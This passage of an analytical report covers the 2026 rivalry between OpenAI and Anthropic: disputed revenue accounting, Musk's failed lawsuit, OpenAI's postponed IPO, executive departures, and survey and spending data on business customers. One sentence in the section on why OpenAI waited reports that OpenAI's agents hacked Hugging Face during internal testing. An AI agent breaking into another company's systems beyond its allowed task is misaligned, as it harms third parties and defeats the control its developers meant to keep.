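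Her figure of $8 billion is also doubtful. Two days before the memo, Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, gave the same number as the most that OpenAI would add to its own run rate by counting gross revenue. That fits OpenAI's 20% cut. If customers spent $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI would book $2 billion and leave out $8 billion.

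The number is harder to believe when applied to Anthropic. It amounts to 27% of a $30 billion run rate, so cloud partners would have to keep 27 cents of every dollar Anthropic reported, including dollars from direct sales. If half of Anthropic's sales went through partners, the partners would have to keep 53 cents of each dollar they handled. In September, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%. That person may have wanted to defend the company, but the estimate would require partners to keep a much smaller share of sales.

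The choice of method did change the ranking in April:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $30 billion | $24 billion | Anthropic |
| Net, with Dresser's correction | $22 billion | $24 billion | OpenAI |
| Net, with a correction of 6–10% | $27–28 billion | $24 billion | Anthropic |
| Gross, with $8 billion added to OpenAI | $30 billion | $32 billion | OpenAI |

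OpenAI could have less revenue than Anthropic on a net basis but more on a gross basis because it kept so little of what customers paid for its models on Azure. Gizmodo noted that Dresser's correction was just large enough to put Anthropic behind OpenAI. She did not apply the same standard to OpenAI, which also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue and reports its sales before deducting that payment. After that deduction, OpenAI's run rate would have been about $19 billion, below Dresser's corrected figure of $22 billion for Anthropic.

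Anthropic was ahead among business customers by either method. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or $24 billion of its April run rate, and just over 40% of OpenAI's, or about $10 billion. Adding $8 billion of Azure sales would raise OpenAI's figure to $18 billion, still $6 billion below Anthropic's. Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion from Anthropic's figure instead would lower it to $16 billion, which is $6 billion above OpenAI's figure on its own net method. The two companies may define a business customer differently, but the definitions would have to differ greatly to close that gap.

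By late May, Anthropic's overall run rate was probably higher than OpenAI's under either accounting method. If Dresser's correction had grown in proportion to Anthropic's sales, it would have cut Anthropic's $47 billion run rate to about $34 billion. OpenAI would have needed to grow by more than 40% in two months to match that. In September, OpenAI was still only on track to reach a run rate above $40 billion, by its own account.

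### Elon Musk's lawsuit

While the companies argued about revenue, a court in Oakland was hearing a lawsuit that could have stopped OpenAI from going public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and profiting from the for-profit company they built. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that Musk, who by then owned the AI company xAI, wanted to harm a rival.

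Musk sought remedies that would have been very hard to reconcile with an IPO. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company whose shares an IPO would sell, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. The maximum payment equals almost 18% of OpenAI's March valuation. Underwriters could hardly have priced the shares while a judge was considering whether to dismantle the company.

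On 18 May, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict depended on whether he had known of the alleged wrongdoing more than three years before suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust.

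Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which the time limit ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer, according to Fortune (2026). Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, since no court has ruled on the accusations themselves. The verdict removed the most immediate legal obstacle to a listing. OpenAI still faced a small chance of a very expensive defeat, but it could describe that risk in its prospectus and investors could weigh it.

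## June to August 2026: two confidential filings and a postponement

On 20 May, two days after the verdict in Musk's lawsuit, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, might submit its draft S-1 as early as that Friday, and wanted to list in the autumn. A source told Reuters the same day that the submission would come within weeks, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (2026).

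Anthropic announced its submission first, writing on 1 June that it had submitted its draft that day. OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), writing only that it had "recently submitted" one. Accounts that date OpenAI's submission to May seem to rest on reports of 20 May, which described preparation, while others use the announcement date of 8 June. OpenAI submitted between those two dates but has not published the day. The submission is usually dated to June, but it could have happened in the last days of May, before Anthropic's.

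OpenAI said in the same notice that it expected the news to leak, so it was "just announcing it". It had not chosen a date, and thought the listing might be "a while" away because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It said this before any of the market trouble that it later reportedly cited for the postponement. OpenAI was also working toward a tender offer, which lets existing holders sell some of their shares while the company stays private, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

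Friar was more positive about a listing. "I want us to be ready," she told the Associated Press in an interview published in The Journal's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. She said that public markets are much larger than private ones and that OpenAI was measuring its revenue the way a public company has to report it.

Most observers still expected both companies to list in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said Anthropic could go public in mid-August if it moved as fast as SpaceX had. It also said OpenAI would probably have published its S-1 by the time Anthropic set a price, so investors could compare the two.

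### SpaceX tests the market

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, set the price of its IPO on 11 June. It also owns the AI company xAI and was spending heavily on computing, so its shares gave OpenAI and Anthropic an early indication of how public investors would treat a very large, loss-making company with AI ambitions.

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, more than twice as much as Saudi Aramco in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The underwriters also had an option on 83.3 million more shares, worth about $11 billion at that price, which explains why later reports, such as Deccan Chronicle's *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026), put the total above $85 billion. The offer valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion. By the end of the first day, the company was worth more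 than $2 trillion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The price then rose steeply for a few days and fell almost as fast:

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, offer | $135 | |
| 12 June, first close | $160.95 | +19% |
| Mid-June, highest trade | $225.64 | +67% |
| 23 June, lowest trade that month | $147.11 | +9% |
| 25 June, close | about $153 | +13% |
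| 15 July | $134 | −1% |
| 30 October, close | $134.72 | −0.2% |

The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributes the fall partly to profit-taking and partly to worries about higher interest rates and debt-funded AI spending. SpaceX had sold $25 billion of bonds in June, the month of its IPO. The shares later recovered but ended October below the offer price again, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026). They fell below it once more on 20 November, according to Moadel's *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk* (2026).

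A company receives the offer price whatever its shares do afterwards, so SpaceX kept its $85 billion. When reports of OpenAI's delay appeared on 25 June, anyone who had bought SpaceX shares in the IPO was still 13% ahead. The losses fell on people who had bought in the excitement of the days after the IPO. SpaceX's IPO had not failed, but it gave OpenAI's advisers evidence that enthusiasm for such a company could fade within two weeks. This mattered because OpenAI had promised to reserve part of its own IPO for individual investors.

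### Altman's trillion-dollar condition

On 25 June the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward waiting until 2027 to go public. The newspaper cited three people involved in the discussions, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Advisers had told Altman that OpenAI could list in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion, or sooner at a lower one. Altman called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter". The advisers pointed to SpaceX's falling shares and unsettled technology markets, and warned that individual investors were unlikely to be enthusiastic.

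Quartz compares the $1 trillion valuation with OpenAI's March valuation of $730 billion before the new money, a rise of 37%. Including that money, the March valuation was $852 billion, so Altman wanted 17% more than the last investors had paid. Advisers who doubted that the market would pay $1 trillion were suggesting that OpenAI's value had grown little since March, or had fallen.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, treats the decision to wait as almost equivalent to a real test of demand. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, argues that a company confident of getting $1 trillion would have gone ahead, so waiting shows that management expected less. That inference about management is fair, but the decision is weaker evidence of what investors would have paid, because OpenAI had not yet held any pre-IPO meetings with them, as Dina noted at the time. The advisers were estimating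 demand from SpaceX's share price and their own experience, without an order book.

SoftBank's shares immediately fell as much as 13% in a day, their steepest drop since August 2024. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped. SoftBank, a Japanese company, expected to have about $65 billion invested in OpenAI by October. A strategist quoted by The Decoder said a listing would have given much of SoftBank's portfolio a visible market price. Companies that own stakes in many others usually trade for less than those stakes are worth, and a visible price might have narrowed that discount. The drop shows how firmly SoftBank's investors had counted on a listing in 2026. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own value, since a delay alone would have disappointed them.

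### The disagreement with Friar

Friar had preferred a 2027 IPO since at least October 2025. By spring she was reportedly arguing with Altman, who wanted to list in the fourth quarter or even in September. According to The Information, as summarized in Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, she doubted that OpenAI would be ready in 2026 and feared that slowing revenue growth might not support Altman's plan to spend $600 billion on servers. The same report alleged that OpenAI had left her out of important discussions about infrastructure and financing.

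Her reported doubts about readiness concerned disclosure as much as paperwork. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* notes that an extra year would give OpenAI time to meet public reporting requirements and narrow the gap between its commitments and its revenue. A private company can cut a spending plan from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and explain the change to a few dozen investors. To go public, it has to state in a prospectus which contracts it must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can be sued if the description is misleading. This gives a finance chief good reason to want those numbers settled before the prospectus is published.

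Neither Altman nor Friar has publicly confirmed this disagreement, and the accounts of it rely on unnamed sources. Friar's June remarks about being ready are compatible with such a disagreement, because a company can submit a draft early to keep its options open. That would also explain why OpenAI submitted one while warning that the listing might be a while away.

### Second-quarter results

In August both companies gave prospective or existing investors their results for April to June. Anthropic reported preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*. The *Wall Street Journal* put the figure at $11.6 billion and also obtained OpenAI's results, which The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*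 reports:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Growth between the quarters | 18% | 145% |
| Operating result, second quarter | loss of $12.3 billion | small adjusted profit |

Anthropic, already ahead on valuation and probably on run rate, now also had more revenue for a completed quarter, which is harder to dispute.

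Anthropic's second-quarter revenue remains higher than OpenAI's after accounting for cloud sales. Anthropic's cloud partners would have to keep 42% of its reported revenue to bring it down to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Even Dresser's disputed April correction of 27% would leave $8.5 billion. Counting OpenAI's sales gross instead would add $8 billion a year, as estimated in April, and raise its second-quarter revenue to about $8.7 billion. From January 2025 to June 2026, however, OpenAI took in more overall, about $25.5 billion compared with Anthropic's $21 billion.

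The profit figures are much less comparable. OpenAI's loss includes the cost of paying employees in shares. Anthropic's profit was "adjusted", and Rolfes says an earlier forecast of about $559 million left out that cost and benefited from an introductory discount on computing bought from SpaceX. OpenAI's loss also includes non-cash costs. In the first quarter, its operating loss was $9.3 billion, but it burned about $3.7 billion in cash. Still, its quarterly loss grew by $3 billion while its revenue grew by $1 billion, and accounting differences between the two companies can't explain that change.

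Some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed, the *Journal* reported, though the company's growth was remarkable by almost any other comparison. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, calculates that OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. It notes that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100% a year. An 18% rise in one quarter is equivalent to about 94% a year, so OpenAI's growth had slowed sharply in the spring and must have sped up again after June for its run rate to reach $40 billion by August.

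### The summer departures

Three of OpenAI's best-known executives left within about a month. Simo, who had been on medical leave since April, stepped down in July to concentrate on her health and became an adviser. Brad Lightcap announced on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new". Dresser left two days later, after eight months in the job.

Lightcap had the longest history at OpenAI. He joined in 2018, served as finance chief until 2022 and then as chief operating officer until April 2026, when he moved to special projects. In *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, Forlini (2026) considers his exit the most significant of the year because he built so many of the company's departments, including finance and legal.

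The other two departures probably mattered more to the rivalry with Anthropic. In March, Simo had set the strategy of concentrating on business customers, and in April, Dresser had forecast that enterprise revenue would reach parity by the end of the year. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, had also left in June, five months after returning from another start-up. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost much of the team meant to carry out its shift to business customers. Several people responsible for safety and ethics also left over the summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety.

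Some of OpenAI's backers worried about instability in its leadership, according to CNBC reporting summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. Brockman told CNBC that the turnover was not "actually that atypical". He argued that people treat every exit from OpenAI as a warning because the company attracts so much attention.

Brockman had taken over the product organization when Simo went on leave, and was building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic among business customers, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources described the exits as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. To replace Dresser, OpenAI hired Dali Rajic, the president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a Google-owned cybersecurity company. Brockman wrote that Rajic would turn what the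 company had learned into "repeatable execution".

These explanations are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI was removing underperformers, investors had reason to ask what had gone wrong with enterprise sales. If this was ordinary turnover, it was at least unlucky that so many of the people in charge of one strategy left within ten weeks. Money may also have been a reason to leave. OpenAI had recently bought shares from its employees, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million. Executives who have already sold some of their shares have less reason to wait for an IPO.

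### Friar gives a date

In the week after Dresser's exit, Friar told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March let OpenAI choose when to go public. She told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, saying "We are running our own race." CNBC obtained her remarks from two people familiar with them.

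According to her slides, OpenAI's run rate had grown 35% since the start of July, and its enterprise run rate 50%. The 35% figure is plausible. With a run rate of just over $40 billion in August, it implies about $30 billion at the end of June. That is a little above the second quarter's annualized revenue of $26.8 billion, as expected for a growing company. She also said Codex had reached 20 million weekly users, up from 3 million in April.

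The two growth rates also indicate how fast business revenue was gaining on consumer revenue. If enterprise customers still supplied 40% of the run rate at the start of July, the share Dresser had given in early June, they would have supplied about 44% by the time of the meeting. If they had started at 45%, they would already have reached half. OpenAI gave shareholders more detail on enterprise revenue in August.

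Anthropic remained well ahead on run rate. It had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), up 38% from the $47 billion it had passed in May. OpenAI had grown by almost as much in only seven weeks. Friar could therefore present the second quarter as a low point, although seven weeks of growth after new models came out in July was a short record to support that claim.

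### Why OpenAI waited

Price is the best-documented reason for the delay. Several people close to the talks described the same choice, which Altman settled by refusing to accept a valuation below $1 trillion. Poor market conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic continued to prepare its own listing in the same market. Companies had raised $256.4 billion in IPOs by mid-August, more than in any full year since 2021, though SpaceX accounted for about a third of that. Investors were clearly willing to buy new shares, but they might not have paid the price Altman wanted for OpenAI's.

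That doubt stems from OpenAI's results. At a valuation of $1 trillion, investors would have paid about 37 times OpenAI's annualized second-quarter revenue. In May they had paid 21 times Anthropic's run rate, or 29 times if cloud partners' share, assumed to be as much as 30%, is deducted. Rolfes calculates that at Anthropic's multiple of about 20.5, OpenAI would need a run rate of roughly $49 billion to be worth $1 trillion. Its run rate in June was little more than half that. An earlier PitchBook note, *OpenAI* (2026), had judged a 2026 listing unrealistic because the company had missed several monthly revenue targets and lost ground to Anthropic in coding and enterprise sales. Price and weak results are therefore hard to separate as reasons for the postponement, because faster growth in the spring might have secured Altman his $1 trillion valuation in the autumn.

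Rolfes also suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid having its 2025 accounts compared with Anthropic's first operating profit. A listing in 2027 would make 2026 the most recent full year in the prospectus, but that may not help much. OpenAI had operating losses of $21.6 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the roughly $21 billion reported for all of 2025. The 2026 accounts would show much higher revenue and much higher losses.

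Of the explanations for the postponement, a lack of readiness is the hardest to assess from outside. Rolfes dismisses it too readily, arguing that only the price was left to settle because OpenAI had submitted its draft, hired banks and won in court. By 25 June the SEC had held the draft for five weeks at most, and possibly for less than three. First comments usually take about four weeks, so OpenAI may not have known yet what it would have to correct. But the advisers did offer Altman a faster listing at a lower price, so they presumably believed the company could finish the work in time. Friar's concerns probably made waiting more attractive without forcing it.

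*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman gave another reason in September for ruling out a 2026 listing, which was that OpenAI had a lot to do on "safety and alignment" and on cooperation with governments. Both that article and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quote him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, and it had paused some model training. The incident may have made OpenAI more determined to wait, but it cannot have caused the original delay, because it became public weeks after the company was reported to be leaning toward 2027.

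Waiting also had disadvantages. Lise Buyer, an IPO adviser quoted in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, said the first company to list influences which measures and rivals investors use to judge the second, although the second can learn from the first's difficulties. Rolfes told Morningstar that a delay would hurt OpenAI the most because it was "under capital pressure today", but wrote in July that nothing compelled it to list.

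OpenAI's own projections suggest that it could afford to delay an IPO beyond 2026, but not for long. It expected to burn about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, or $90 billion in total. The March round provided $87 billion, excluding $35 billion that Amazon had made conditional on an IPO or a technological milestone. OpenAI would have spent nearly all of the $87 billion by the end of 2027 unless it grew faster, cut its spending or raised more.

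## What spending data and surveys show about business customers

Faster growth would make OpenAI's money last longer, and since March the company has sought that growth mainly from businesses. Several outside organizations track how businesses choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some count the firms that pay each company, some count dollars or tokens, and others survey buyers. The results differ so much that each company leads on at least one measure.

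### Who measures what

The most closely watched figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. A business counts as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic if it paid that company anything during the month, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $1 million.

Ramp's index misses free use and employees' personal accounts. It also misses large companies that pay their bills through other providers, as Marshall notes in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). Ramp identifies AI purchases from the seller's name and the lines on the bill, so it could easily overlook a model that is one item in a big cloud bill. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September,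 but its sample consists of Ramp's customers, who lean toward technology and smaller companies.

Ramp also publishes weekly data on dollars and tokens from customers that use its software to manage their AI bills. It warns that this smaller group does not represent all the AI spending on its platform.

OpenRouter sells developers access to hundreds of models through a single API and records how many tokens they use and how much they spend. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Few of OpenRouter's customers are large enterprises, and more than half of its usage in 2025 came from outside the United States.

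*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, relies on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers. The polling company Morning Consult conducted it between 8 and 26 September, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The respondents oversaw more than $4 billion of AI spending.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) points out. Menlo published the report on 3 November, 16 days before Anthropic's listing, when it stood to gain if Anthropic's market share looked strong. On its website, Menlo now congratulates Anthropic on the IPO "from your partners at Menlo Ventures". The report marks OpenRouter with the same asterisk as Anthropic, which suggests that Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter.

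The news site VentureBeat runs monthly surveys of people who buy or work on AI at organizations with at least 100 employees. Respondents choose to take part, and the samples are small. The August survey that Marshall used had 169 qualified answers.

US Census Bureau data do not show whose AI businesses use. The bureau asks firms whether they have used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, according to The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*.

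### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI still had two and a half times as many paying businesses as Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Its share slipped by a point in November while Anthropic continued to gain, as Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reports. Anthropic took the lead in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and has kept it since:

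| Month | Firms paying OpenAI | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | |
| May 2026 | 39% | 41% | |
| July 2026 | 39.7% | 43.5% | |
| August 2026 | 39.5% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| September 2026 | 40.6% | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% |

Ramp changed its method in June, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains, and the change probably accounts for most of OpenAI's apparent seven-point gain between April and May. The shares for 2025 and April 2026 are therefore not comparable with the later ones. Sources also differ on when OpenAI overtook Anthropic. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) puts it in May.

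Most of Anthropic's new customers do not seem to have dropped OpenAI. Anthropic gained 20 points in the six months to April, helped by Claude Code, while OpenAI lost only 3.5. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reported in early 2026 that 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier.

Kharazian doubted that Anthropic's lead was secure. One of his reasons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, was that Anthropic earns more when customers run its expensive models, which gives those customers a motive to look for cheaper ones. Uber's chief technology officer had already said the company had used up its AI budget for 2026.

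### Why customer counts and dollars can disagree

Kharazian (2026) finds in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Among firms that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median for the top 1% was about $10,200, or 625 times as much.

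With spending this concentrated, one company can easily have more customers and the other more revenue. Suppose that 358 of 1,000 firms pay OpenAI and 143 pay Anthropic, the same shares as on Ramp in October 2025. If ten firms each spend $52,000 a month on Anthropic and $28,000 on OpenAI, and the rest spend $400 a month with each supplier they use, Anthropic receives about $573,000 a month and OpenAI about $419,000.

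| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heavy spenders | 10 × $28,000 = $280,000 | 10 × $52,000 = $520,000 |
| Other customers | 348 × $400 = $139,200 | 133 × $400 = $53,200 |
| Number of customers | 358 | 143 |
| Monthly revenue | $419,200 | $573,200 |

In a hypothetical example with invented amounts, Anthropic has 40% as many customers as OpenAI but earns 37% more. The result resembles the real market in 2025, when Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise API spending and OpenAI received 27%.

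Revenue can also shift without any firm joining or leaving. If the ten heavy spenders split their spending evenly between the two companies, OpenAI's revenue rises to $539,200 and Anthropic's falls to $453,200. OpenAI then leads in revenue, although each company has as many customers as before. A recovery that begins among existing heavy users would therefore appear in spending data long before Ramp's count of firms.

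### Did OpenAI recover after July?

The spending data for July to September show a recovery for OpenAI. In July, businesses on Ramp spent only about 75% as much on Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, as on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026). The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI because a government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for a time, and the model returned only on 1 July. It also leaves out Anthropic's cheaper models.

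In August, Kharazian said that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic on Ramp in the third quarter. He wrote that developers were increasingly choosing Sol, and that Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and data-retention rules. Ramp would not give TechCrunch the underlying dollar amounts.

The evidence for OpenAI was strongest in September. In the week of 7 September, customers of OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. On Ramp, spending on OpenAI's new Astra model passed spending on Fable. OpenAI's share of firms in Ramp's count also rose by 1.1 percentage points that month, compared with 0.2 for Anthropic's.

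Much of this had reversed by late October among the customers whose token bills Ramp tracks:

| | Week to 25 September | Week to 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of token spending | 51.3% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI's share of token spending | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| Anthropic's average price per million tokens | $0.73 | $0.61 |
| OpenAI's average price per million tokens | $0.80 | $0.46 |

Total token spending rose 8.9% between those weeks, so spending on OpenAI fell by about 14% and spending on Anthropic rose by about 28%. OpenAI's customers used roughly 27% more of its tokens than four weeks earlier, but the average price they paid had fallen by 42%.

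By contrast, Ramp's monthly figures show faster growth for OpenAI. According to Kharazian, token spending in October as a whole was 2.1% higher than in September for OpenAI and 0.5% higher for Anthropic. Both sets of figures can be right if late September was an unusually good time for OpenAI, soon after Astra had overtaken Fable. If shares can move by nine points in four weeks, though, a single week's figures are weak evidence of which company is winning.

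Early figures can also change. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, but Ramp's dashboard later showed $8,568 for August. Spending may therefore not have fallen, which matters because investors were interested in signs that heavy users were cutting back.

OpenAI's share of firms has hardly recovered. It rose 0.9 percentage points from July to October while Anthropic's rose 1.3, so Anthropic's lead grew from 3.8 points to 4.2. OpenAI seems to have won more work from firms that already used AI heavily, without adding customers faster than Anthropic. That fits Friar's statement in August that enterprise sales had risen sharply since the start of July. Because so much of the revenue comes from so few firms, these gains are valuable, but OpenAI could lose them as quickly as it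 made them.

OpenAI did even better in VentureBeat's August survey. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for building AI agents, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. But Microsoft had led in April, May and July, and Anthropic in June. Marshall attributes these changes to differences in who answered and treats the August result as a snapshot, so it can't show that OpenAI had recovered.

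### Menlo's estimate and how it compares

Menlo's September survey shows both companies gaining at the expense of others. It measures spending on APIs, which leaves out fixed subscriptions such as ChatGPT plans for employees and so probably favors Anthropic:

| Share of enterprise API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

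Menlo's conflict of interest is a good reason to compare these shares with other evidence. The simplest way is to ignore all other suppliers and work out how much of the two companies' combined total goes to Anthropic:

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, main agent platform | August | 25% |
| OpenRouter, spending | Week of 7 September | Under 50% |
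| Ramp, token spending | Week to 25 September | 54% |
| Menlo, API spending | September | 64% |
| Ramp, firms paying | October | 52% |
| Ramp, token spending | Week to 23 October | 63% |

Menlo's figure is well above Ramp's for the same weeks of September but almost equal to Ramp's for late October. Respondents may have been thinking of a longer period than a single week. By the companies' own figures for April, Anthropic was even further ahead, with about 71% of their combined business revenue. So there is no clear sign that Menlo exaggerated Anthropic's share, though its exact number is less trustworthy because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic.

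Menlo's estimate of the whole market is more doubtful. It calculates that by September enterprises were spending $122.7 billion a year on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. If businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue, they were paying it at most about $64 billion a year, even at its October run rate. Counting half of OpenAI's run rate as business revenue would add about $20 billion. That would leave about $39 billion for Google, nearly a third of the total, even though Menlo gives Google only 9% of API spending. Menlo may define enterprise spending more broadly than the companies do, but its total is not a reliable basis for estimating how much OpenAI or Anthropic can grow.

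The spending measures and Ramp's count of firms all show Anthropic ahead by late October. The clearest exceptions are data from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly developers, and VentureBeat's August survey, whose respondents were mostly from mid-sized companies outside technology. Neither group includes many of the heavy spenders who determine which company earns more.

### Paying both and switching

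Most of each company's customers on Ramp now also pay the other. In October, 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). That is at least half of the firms that pay for AI and at least 70% of OpenAI's customers.

Kharazian offered two explanations for this overlap when it was smaller. Firms may want one model for engineers and another for salespeople, or they may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. If most firms were only running trials, the overlap should eventually shrink. It appears to have grown instead, though Ramp has changed its method, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

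A firm that already pays both OpenAI and Anthropic can move new work between them without signing a new contract or setting up a new account. Many of these firms also use gateways, software that connects their applications to AI suppliers and lets engineers change models by editing one line of code.

Replacing the model inside a finished application takes much longer. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on a VentureBeat survey from October in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year. Of those:

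- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month.
- 13% found it almost as easy as changing a setting.
- 45% saw worse results and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model.

The survey did not cover whether the new model came from a different supplier. Some of these companies may only have moved from one Claude or GPT model to the next, so the results do not measure how often customers leave OpenAI or Anthropic. They do show that changing models involves much of the same work even when customers stay with their supplier.

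Changing models is difficult because engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit one model's behavior, and a new model may respond to them differently, said Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box. PayPal had also fine-tuned models, which means training them further on its own examples, and had to repeat the work for every new model. It has since decided to do less fine-tuning, which should also make it easier to change suppliers.

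Programming work is probably easier to switch between providers, because a developer can give the next task to Codex instead of Claude Code without rebuilding a product that customers depend on. An executive at the freelance marketplace Upwork told VentureBeat that he would let a second model finish a coding challenge, but would "probably stick to the existing model" in a production system. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending on Ramp that Kharazian could assign to a department. The largest part of the market may therefore also be the most likely to switch providers, which would help explain how OpenAI gained and lost ground so quickly in the autumn.

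Customer support may be steadier, because it often runs on finished applications. It made up 13.3% of that spending in October, up from 0.8% in June. But Kharazian expects these customers to choose fast, cheap models, so support may bring in less money than programming.

### Google, Amazon and SpaceX

The measures disagree more about Google than about any other supplier. In July, only 6.2% of businesses on Ramp paid for Google's AI, but Ramp's count may miss companies that get Google's models as part of its office software, Google Workspace. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 68% of enterprises used Google Cloud or Gemini in production, compared with 41% for OpenAI. The Google figure includes companies that rent Google's computers and may not use its models.

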